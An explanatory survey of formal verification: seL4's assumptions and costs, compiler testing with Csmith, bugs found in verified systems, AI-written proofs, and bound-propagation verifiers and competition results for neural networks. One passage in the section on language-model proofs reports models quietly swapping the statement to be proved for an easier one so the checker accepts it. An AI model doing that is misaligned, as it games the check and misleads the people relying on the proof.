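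Under the proof's assumptions, the verified code cannot crash, loop forever or read outside an array, so the missing comparison in the list function could not have survived in it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The hardware must work as the model describes, about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel must be correct, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets does not cover timing, and Sison (2026) recounts an earlier finding that some processors offer no way to close certain timing leaks. Heiser (2026) adds in *seL4* that the proofs still apply only to a single processor core.

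The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues conceded that, as a cynic might say, the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they pointed out that the specification is easier to reason about and is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. The team later proved that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

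Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 verified lines of C in the original kernel, or about 700 lines per person-year of seL4-specific proof. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. At the same rate, 20 million lines would take nearly 30,000 person-years. That estimate is optimistic, because Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Engineers can instead use a small verified kernel to isolate large unverified programs from each other. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

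### Random programs against a verified compiler

The seL4 team at first had to make the risky assumption that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so they compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the others, it was probably wrong. The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflow of a signed integer.

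In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. At least 124 of these were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. CompCert, one of the 11 compilers tested, has a machine-checked proof that covers this part. The team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no middle-end bugs.

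They did find bugs elsewhere in CompCert, including six in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. One affected a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, the result of comparing the numbers as if neither had a sign, which turns −1 into a very large number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover such conversions. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. These two did no harm, because the next tool in the chain rejected the impossible instructions.

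This is unusually good evidence for proof, because Csmith put verified and unverified compilers through the same kind of test. But Csmith's programs contained no decimal fractions, text strings or recursion, so it could have missed bugs in how CompCert handles those.

The seL4 team dealt with the compiler differently. They spent about two person-years building an automatic check that the machine code GCC produces for the kernel matches the meaning the proof gives to the C code. GCC can still have bugs, as long as none of them affects seL4.

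### Where verified systems still failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. It found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
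| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries led IronFleet's verifier to accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | |

Protocols are hard to get right, and the team found many known protocol bugs in mature unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, but found none. This is some evidence that verification prevents such bugs, although three prototypes are a small sample.

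Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Most of the 11 came from wrong assumptions about the environment, such as that the network never delivers a message twice. In one case, verified code in Verdi ran out of memory and crashed when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof did not consider memory use. The shim, the specification and the helper scripts typically total only a few hundred lines, so developers can test them heavily. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

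### Wrong proofs and incomplete statements

A proof can be wrong, in which case the checker should have rejected it, or it can be correct but establish less than users need.

Proof checkers rarely accept wrong proofs, but the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, that let it accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Checking a proof with a second, independently written checker is a good defence, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both.

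A second checker does not help when the statement being proved is incomplete. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that filters out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If a client asks a server altered this way to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter can go up by 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code. Whether this counts as a bug depends on what users were entitled to expect, which a proof cannot determine.

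Developers can at least test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably leaves something out. The tool can't detect a requirement that both the programmers and the specification's writers forgot, because there is no code to disable.

### The dispute over proof as a general remedy

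De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs would never matter to software the way they matter to mathematics. They had predicted in an earlier version that program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose". Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They argued that nobody would do that for a long, tedious proof about a program, and that real programs change constantly and have complex specifications.

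Some practitioners were relieved by the paper. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to the paper in the same letters pages. In later remarks on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He complained that it offered a choice between ignoring verification altogether and accepting an unrealistic view of it that only naive enthusiasts held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

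The argument that program proofs need interested readers is much weaker now, because computers check the seL4 proofs after every change to the code. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, so the social process applies to those instead of the proofs.

The argument about change has held up better. Klein and colleagues report that adding one feature changed less than 5% of seL4's code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on. Small local improvements that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. But the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, whereas developers of unverified software are still fixing mistakes from decades ago.

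Proof has therefore been useful mainly for small, clearly specified components that many other programs use. Lean (2026) lists two recent industrial examples. Amazon's cloud service uses a verified program, with over 12,000 lines of proof, to generate the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in shared data. Microsoft is verifying parts of its core cryptographic library in the form its engineers wrote them. Lamport's complaint fits this record well, since neither company had to verify everything to benefit.

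### Proofs written by language models

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the labour of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory. Language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects bad proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a model can make many attempts at little risk.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a model called AutoReal-Prover on 660 theorems from the existing proof of the seL4 kernel. The model proved 341 of them, or 51.67%, with up to 256 attempts at each. It had reached 46.36% with 64 attempts and 50.00% with 128, so more attempts would probably add little. An earlier system, Selene, achieved at best 27.06%, but on a different sample of seL4 theorems. AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.88% of the theorems it was tested on from other verification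 projects.

These rates overstate how much of the original work a model could have done. The seL4 team had already worked out which theorems and invariants the proof needed. Their proofs are also public, so some may have been in the model's training data. Proving only some of the theorems would also leave the kernel unverified.

General coding agents, which can run the checker and revise their work, are doing better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that Claude Code and Codex outperformed specialised proof systems in Coq, another proof assistant. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result but seldom had to explain the reasoning. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*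 (2026) describes agents that wrote the code, specification and proof for an interpreter with 47 instructions. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, but a language model also wrote the tests.

Formally verified programs are still small. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, several times the length of all the proofs for the seL4 microkernel combined. Length is evidently less of an obstacle than it was, but seL4 also needed a specification thousands of lines long, whereas Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line.

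A test of lean-zip, a verified compression program that AI agents wrote in Lean, suggests that the flaws in such software will be in a familiar place, the parts that the proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing the program with heavy use of Claude. In results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code, but they revealed two bugs outside the proofs. One, in behaviour that nobody had specified, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

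Language models also make it more likely that the statement being proved is incomplete or altered. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a model sometimes replaces the statement it should prove with an easier one and proves that, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker accepts the result because the proof of the easier statement is valid. Somebody has to compare the new statement with the original. If an agent also wrote the specification, the only original is a request in ordinary language.

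## How is a property of a neural network proved?

One way to prove a property of a ReLU network is to search through the on-off patterns of its nodes, which may take impossibly long. A quicker way is to calculate limits that the outputs cannot exceed, but these are often too loose to show whether the property holds. The leading verifiers combine the two, calculating limits and splitting the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose.

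### Stating the problem

A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It must decide whether

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For local robustness at an image c, X contains every image in which each pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in c. If c shows a 3, Y contains every list of scores in which 3 scores higher than the other nine digits.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reduces such properties to whether a single number is always positive. To compare 3 with 7, an added node subtracts the score for 7 from the score for 3. Further layers compute the smallest of the nine differences, one for each other digit. The network is robust at c if this smallest difference is positive for every image in X, so the verifier only has to determine the sign of its minimum over X. Gradient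 descent, the method used in training, can search for low values, but it may stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings without being the lowest overall, so it cannot prove that the minimum is positive.

A network with one input and two ReLU nodes, p and q, is enough to illustrate the methods:

p = ReLU(x + 0.5)
q = ReLU(x)
y = p − q

The task is to prove that y ≤ 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1. A graph would show this, since y is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and stays there, but nobody can draw such a graph for a network with 784 inputs.

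### Going through the cases

Node p is on when x is above −0.5, and node q is on when x is above 0. This gives four patterns:

| p | q | Inputs | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | −0.5 to 0 | x + 0.5, at most 0.5 |
| on | on | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | |

No pattern allows y to exceed 0.6, which proves the property. In a larger network, each pattern gives a linear program, the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear conditions. A node is undecided if it is on for some inputs in X and off for others. Computers solve a single linear program quickly, but a network with n undecided nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ linear programs.

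Most nodes are usually decided, because X is small. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs and let each pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. On average, only about 312 nodes were undecided per image. Those nodes still allow up to 10⁹⁴ patterns, so a solver must rule out most patterns without checking each one.

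Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose an undecided node's sum c lies between l and u, and its output is d. They introduced a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with these conditions:

d ≥ 0
d ≥ c
d ≤ u·a
d ≤ c − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the conditions force d to be 0, so the node is off. If a = 1, they force d to equal c, so the node is on. A standard solver searches through the values of a, and drops a group of on/off patterns once a linear program shows that the group can't contain a counterexample. The limits l and u have to be tight for the search to be fast. When the team calculated them for all possible images rather than only those near the image being tested, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds.

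Other verifiers use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique from software verification that combines a search over true-or-false choices with arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes a solver of this kind. When a partial choice of states leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the nodes responsible and excludes that combination of their states from the rest of the search. In the example, it would record that p cannot be off while q is on. Even in a network with hundreds of undecided nodes, one such record about two of them rules out a quarter of all patterns.

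*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays choosing whether each ReLU node is on or off. The program lets a node's output disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits a node into an on case and an off case only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues tested the program on networks with 300 ReLU nodes from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others. Proving one property for 41 of these networks took over four days of computing and about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the on-off patterns that 300 nodes allow.

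### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a property has a counterexample is NP-complete. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to check, though they may be hard to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

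To show that this question is hard, Katz and colleagues encoded logic formulas as networks. Take the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

and ask whether some choice of true and false values makes it true. Deciding this for every formula of this kind is a well-known NP-complete problem. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A network can then calculate

not A = 1 − A
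A or B or C = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

The second expression is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network computes each of the three brackets in this way and adds the results. The sum is 3 exactly when the whole formula is true, for instance when A is false and C is true. A program that could quickly decide, for any network, whether it can produce a given output could therefore quickly solve any such logic problem.

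The encoding has a loophole, because a network's inputs can be any numbers. If every variable is 0.5, every bracket comes out as 1, even in a formula that no choice of true and false can satisfy. Katz and colleagues added a component to each input that was meant to allow only values close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it let through everything between 0 and 1. They replaced it with

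ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is the distance of x from ½, minus ½, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input rules out all other values.

The original proof had another gap. To belong to NP, a problem needs solutions that are easy to check, and Katz and colleagues proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it. But they had not shown that the counterexample's numbers can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange proposed checking a pattern of on and off nodes instead, since a single linear program shows whether that pattern contains a counterexample. They accepted the result but doubted that the published argument proved it. They also showed that the problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so making networks shallower would not avoid the difficulty.

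NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than those built from logic formulas. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem can be solved efficiently if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however large the rest of the network is. Since a decided ReLU behaves like a linear node, a large network with few undecided ReLUs can be easy to verify. NP-completeness also does not rule out fast verifiers that are sound but sometimes give no answer.

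### Interval bounds

Such fast verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the outputs cannot exceed. The simplest version gives each node a lower and an upper limit. To find the upper limit of a node's sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. It does the reverse for the lower limit. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

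In the example, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so p lies between 0 and 1.5. Node q lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is therefore

y ≤ 1.5 − 0 = 1.5

The bound y ≤ 1.5 is sound, but it is three times the true maximum and too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. For y to reach 1.5, p would need x = 1 while q would need x ≤ 0, which is impossible because both nodes depend on the same x. The calculation misses this because it treats the nodes as independent. In a deep network these errors accumulate, because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

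Interval bounds are still useful because they take little more computation than running the network. They often show that a node is always on or always off, and they provide the limits l and u that the more precise methods need.

### Linear relaxation

Much of the lost information can be kept by expressing the limits as formulas in x. Ehlers did this by enclosing the graph of each undecided ReLU in a triangle. The graph is flat up to 0 and then rises at 45 degrees. A straight line from its left end, where the sum is l, to its right end, where the sum is u, closes the triangle. In symbols:

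d ≥ 0
d ≥ c
d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The triangle contains every combination of sum and output that a ReLU can produce, so any limit that holds for the triangle also holds for the network. It also contains some combinations that a ReLU never produces, such as a positive output for a negative sum. Tjeng and colleagues note that their conditions reduce to the same triangle if a can be any number between 0 and 1. Without the whole-number requirement, the verifier has to solve only one linear program for the entire network.

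For node p, the sum lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the line above its graph is 0.75x + 0.75. Node q is subtracted, so only its lower limits matter, and these are 0 and x. Together they give

y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − max(0, x)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.75. That is half the interval bound but still above 0.6. The line allows p to be 0.75 at x = 0, although its actual value there is 0.5.

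When a fast verifier fails to prove a property, either the property is false or the verifier's bound is too loose, and the result doesn't show which. Tjeng and colleagues compared the bounds of several fast verifiers with exact answers for small networks that classify digits. On average, the best fast verifier could guarantee robustness only to less than half the true distance. For example, it could have proved a network robust to changes of only about 0.05 when the network was robust to changes of 0.1. The gap was wider in deeper networks.

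### Branch and bound

If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem and try again on each part, a method called branch and bound. Smaller parts have tighter bounds. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough.

For x between 0 and 1, both nodes are always on. The verifier can use their exact formulas, and x cancels:

y = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5

For x between −1 and 0, q is always off. The sum of p now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the line above its graph is 0.5x + 0.5, and

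y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 ≤ 0.5

Neither half allows y to exceed 0.6, so the property is proved. Node p was still undecided in the left half, but the bound was already low enough that the verifier didn't have to split it. In large networks, skipping splits like this is how branch and bound can avoid most of the 2ⁿ patterns. The proof also depended on the linear formulas. With plain intervals, the verifier would subtract a number between 0 and 1 from one between 0.5 and 1.5 in the right half, and would still get only y ≤ 1.5.

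Where the verifier splits also matters. If it split at x = 0.5, the bound for the left part would be about 0.67, and it would have to split again. Bunel and colleagues developed a quick way to estimate which ReLU to split next. In some cases their improved methods were almost a hundred times as fast as earlier ones.

Splitting at x = 0 divides the range of the input and also settles the state of q. In larger networks, dividing an input's range and settling a ReLU's state are separate ways to split. Dividing the input range works well for a network with five inputs, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs.

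If the property is false, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. If the task had been to prove y ≤ 0.4, trying x = 0 would have disproved the property.

Splitting on every ReLU can fail to give an answer when the verifier uses fast bounds, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Fast and Complete*. Once every node is settled, the network is linear, but fast bounds can leave out the conditions on the input that go with each node's state. In the example, a verifier that records only that p is off and q is on will use the formula y = 0 − x, which reaches 1 at x = −1. That is above 0.6, and there are no nodes left to split. But no input produces this pattern, because it would have to satisfy both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0. A linear program that includes these conditions detects the contradiction. Xu and colleagues therefore use fast bounds for most of the search and call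 a linear programming solver only when they have to.

### Bounds on graphics processors

A search may need bounds for millions of cases, and linear programming is slow and hard to spread across many processors. Xu and colleagues built on CROWN, a method that calculates linear bounds by matrix multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train networks, multiply matrices quickly.

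The verifier works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every undecided ReLU with one straight line, which lies above or below the ReLU's graph depending on the sign of the weight that follows. When only the inputs remain, it finds the bound by setting each input to one end of its range.

In the example, the line above p is the same as before. The lower limit of q, which was the larger of 0 and x, must now be a single line. Any line αx will do if α is between 0 and 1:

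y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − α)x

For x between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.75 + |0.75 − α|. Setting α = 0 gives 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting α = 1 gives 1.0, and α = 0.75 gives 0.75, which matches the linear program's bound.

Xu and colleagues find good values of α by the gradient method used in training, but they adjust the lines and keep the weights fixed. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound less precise but still valid. In deeper networks the bounds can be tighter than those of an ordinary linear program, because adjusting the lines also improves the limits l and u for intermediate nodes, which are fixed in the linear program. They also calculate bounds for many cases at once. On standard tests their verifier was about 30 times as fast as basic branch and bound with linear programming, and up to three times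 as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026, grew out of this work. Its β part brings the conditions created by splits into the fast calculation. In the impossible case above, x is at least 0, so adding βx to the formula −x can only raise it if β is positive or zero. The result is still a valid upper bound:

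y ≤ −x + βx

With β = 1 the bound falls from 1 to 0, so the verifier can dismiss the case without a linear program. Ladner and colleagues describe a further refinement, cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that tighten the relaxation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' account of Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that no longer need checking. The developers report that it more than halved the time needed to prove that systems controlled by networks are stable.

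Fast arithmetic introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues had already given up exact arithmetic because it was at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but they conceded that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, another competitor, has bounds that allow for rounding, according to its developers. In the example, the proved limit of 0.5 is well below 0.6, so tiny errors would not matter. But if an image's two highest scores were almost equal, a verifier that ignores rounding might declare a false property proved.

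### Training a network to be provable

How tight the bounds are depends on the weights as well as on the function that the network computes. The following network gives exactly the same output as the example for every x:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5))

The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5, so the sum inside the outer ReLU lies between −1 and 0.5. The outer ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does y. Plain intervals now give the true maximum without any splits.

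To find weights with tight bounds, certified training reduces an upper limit on the loss anywhere within ε of each example, calculated by bound propagation. The calculation is simple arithmetic on the weights, so the training program can find the limit's gradient and adjust the weights in small steps, as in ordinary training. Adversarial training instead searches for a harmful change to each example and reduces the loss on the altered version. The search may miss the worst change, so it gives only a lower limit on the worst loss.

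Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had the same arrangement of 4,804 ReLUs but were trained in different ways. Both were trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 0.1.

| | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided ReLUs per image | 121 | 546 |
| ReLUs always off per image | 3,130 | 875 |
| Average verification time | 3.5 seconds | 136 seconds |
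| Errors on unaltered images | 1.89% | 0.96% |
| Errors under the worst change | 4.38% | between 4.21% and 7.21% |

Certified training made verification almost 40 times as fast and let the verifier reach a result for every image, but it also nearly doubled the errors on unaltered images. The last row shows that it didn't necessarily make the network more robust. The verifier ran out of time on about 3% of the images for the adversarially trained network, so that network could be slightly more robust than the certified one or considerably less. Both networks are small and date from the early years of the field, so the differences may not be as large or as small in other networks.

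Certified training for a larger radius produces more errors on unaltered images. With the same arrangement of nodes, the error rate was 1.89% for changes of up to 0.1, 4.23% for 0.2, 11.40% for 0.3 and 26.13% for 0.4. Some of this increase comes from robustness itself. A change of 0.4 to every pixel removes most of the contrast between black and white, so any classifier that withstands it must ignore a lot of detail. But certified training also penalises loose bounds where the network makes no mistake, and so rejects some weights that would have classified well. In the comparison above, it left about 65% of the nodes always off near a given image, against 18% with adversarial training. Nodes that are off contribute nothing to the answer, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

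### Attention and normalisation

These methods work well for ReLU networks because settling a node makes it exactly linear. Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which also contain operations that no finite number of splits can make linear.

Bunel and colleagues note that batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, keeps a network piecewise linear after training, because it then only multiplies and shifts values by fixed numbers. Layer normalisation, which transformers usually use, is harder to handle because it subtracts the average of a layer's current values and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. Suppose a layer has five nodes, and interval bounds show that each value is within 1 of the average and that the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a range from −10 to 10.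 The normalised values always lie between −2 and 2, because a value far from the average also makes the standard deviation large, but interval arithmetic ignores that connection.

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. Attention calculates scores by multiplying pairs of quantities that both vary, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to take an average. Suppose there are two scores, each between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the two quantities being averaged both equal 1, the average must be 1. But interval bounds treat the weights separately, so they give an upper bound of 1.46 on the average.

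Linear relaxation reduces such errors but works less well for products than for ReLUs. For a product of two quantities with ranges of widths v and w, the best linear bounds can be wrong by vw/4. Doubling both ranges quadruples this error, while doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the error of its triangle relaxation. Ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the bounds for a deep transformer can quickly become useless.

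Splitting also helps less, because dividing the range of a product or an exponential reduces the error but never removes it. The search may therefore never prove a property that holds with no margin. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN includes a form of branch and bound for these operations and accepts transformers. It can therefore calculate sound bounds for transformers, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful.

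## Which networks and properties can be proved today?

Verifiers can prove or disprove almost every property that researchers now ask about for small networks with a handful of inputs. For image classifiers trained to be provable, they can guarantee up to two thirds of the answers on small colour images against changes too slight to see, and about one third against changes four times as large. They have also proved properties of a network with 138 million weights, but most of those properties were probably easy to prove. Researchers have barely begun to prove properties of language models. The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

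### How the competition works

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own networks, computers and time limits. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on 3,618 instances involving 553 networks. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The limit was 20 seconds for a small text classifier and 116 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks. Each verifier's team chose one of several rented computers that cost the same, such as one with 32 processors and a GPU or one with 64 processors and no GPU.

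A verifier earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it gave no answer. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if it guessed right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) scored 100.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main part of the competition. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This doesn't show that it could settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask, because researchers proposed the benchmarks and the competing teams voted on them. The α,β-CROWN team was involved in seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main part. Nearly a third of the instances concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights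 each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the instances.

The proposers of several image benchmarks made the competition harder by removing images that a simple bound could already verify. The overall percentage therefore means little, and the results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

### From 300 nodes to 138 million weights

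These are the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Size of each network | Property | Proved | Counter-examples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 nodes | Correct advice across a region of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 weights | Stability | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 weights | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
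| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 weights | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million weights | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million weights | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Local robustness, for one pixel up to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which has 45 networks. Katz and colleagues spent over four days of computing to prove a single property on some of these networks. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 of the benchmark's instances, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Some of the speed comes from better hardware, but a GPU alone would not help a method that had to check millions of cases.

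The 47 counterexamples also show why a complete search is worthwhile. SuperSimple, which follows the gradient towards a violation much as an attacker would, found only 38 of them. For the other nine pairs of network and region, it missed violations that more thorough tools found.

The traffic-sign results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Two of the three classifiers label over 95% of German test signs correctly. The proposers chose three images for each classifier and five perturbation sizes, for a total of 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and no verifier proved any of the other nine. These networks round most of their weights to 1 or −1 to save memory and energy. They also contain abrupt steps, which are hard to handle for methods that rely on smooth or sloping functions.

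VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how many of the 18 are of each sort, or how large the changes are. Fifteen of the proofs took α,β-CROWN between 9 and 26 seconds each, while the last three took about 18 minutes each, so most of the properties probably alter only a small part of the image. Saying that "VGG-16 has been verified" would be badly misleading.

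The vision transformers have about 1/1,800 as many weights as VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 instances unsettled. The number of weights matters less than the number of undecided nodes, and a change to one pixel may leave nearly every node of a huge network decided. The α,β-CROWN team had made the transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers, replacing layer normalisation with the simpler batch normalisation, and allowing each brightness value to change by only 1/255. The two transformers classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

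### How many answers come with a guarantee?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a recent form of certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. He calls the networks state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has larger ones in 200 classes.

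| Images and perturbation radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
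| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks trained to have provable guarantees are less accurate on ordinary images. Classifiers trained without regard to proof have long exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the best network here reaches 85%, and those trained for the larger radius reach only 58%. Few companies would give up so much accuracy for protection against changes of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

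A timeout means the verifier ran for 1,000 seconds without reaching an answer. This happened in 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%, which together took about 35 days of computing. The timeouts matter most in the first two rows. If every unsettled property were true, the standard network's real figure would be 72.6% and the wide network's would be 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, although it looks worse in the table.

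At 8/255, the main obstacle becomes the network rather than the verifier. For 21.7% of test images, the standard network's answer is correct but not proved robust, and timeouts can explain at most 1.3 points of that. For the rest, at least 20% of the test set, some permitted perturbation changes the answer. A perfect verifier would therefore certify at most 1.3 points more, and any larger gain at this radius will have to come from better networks.

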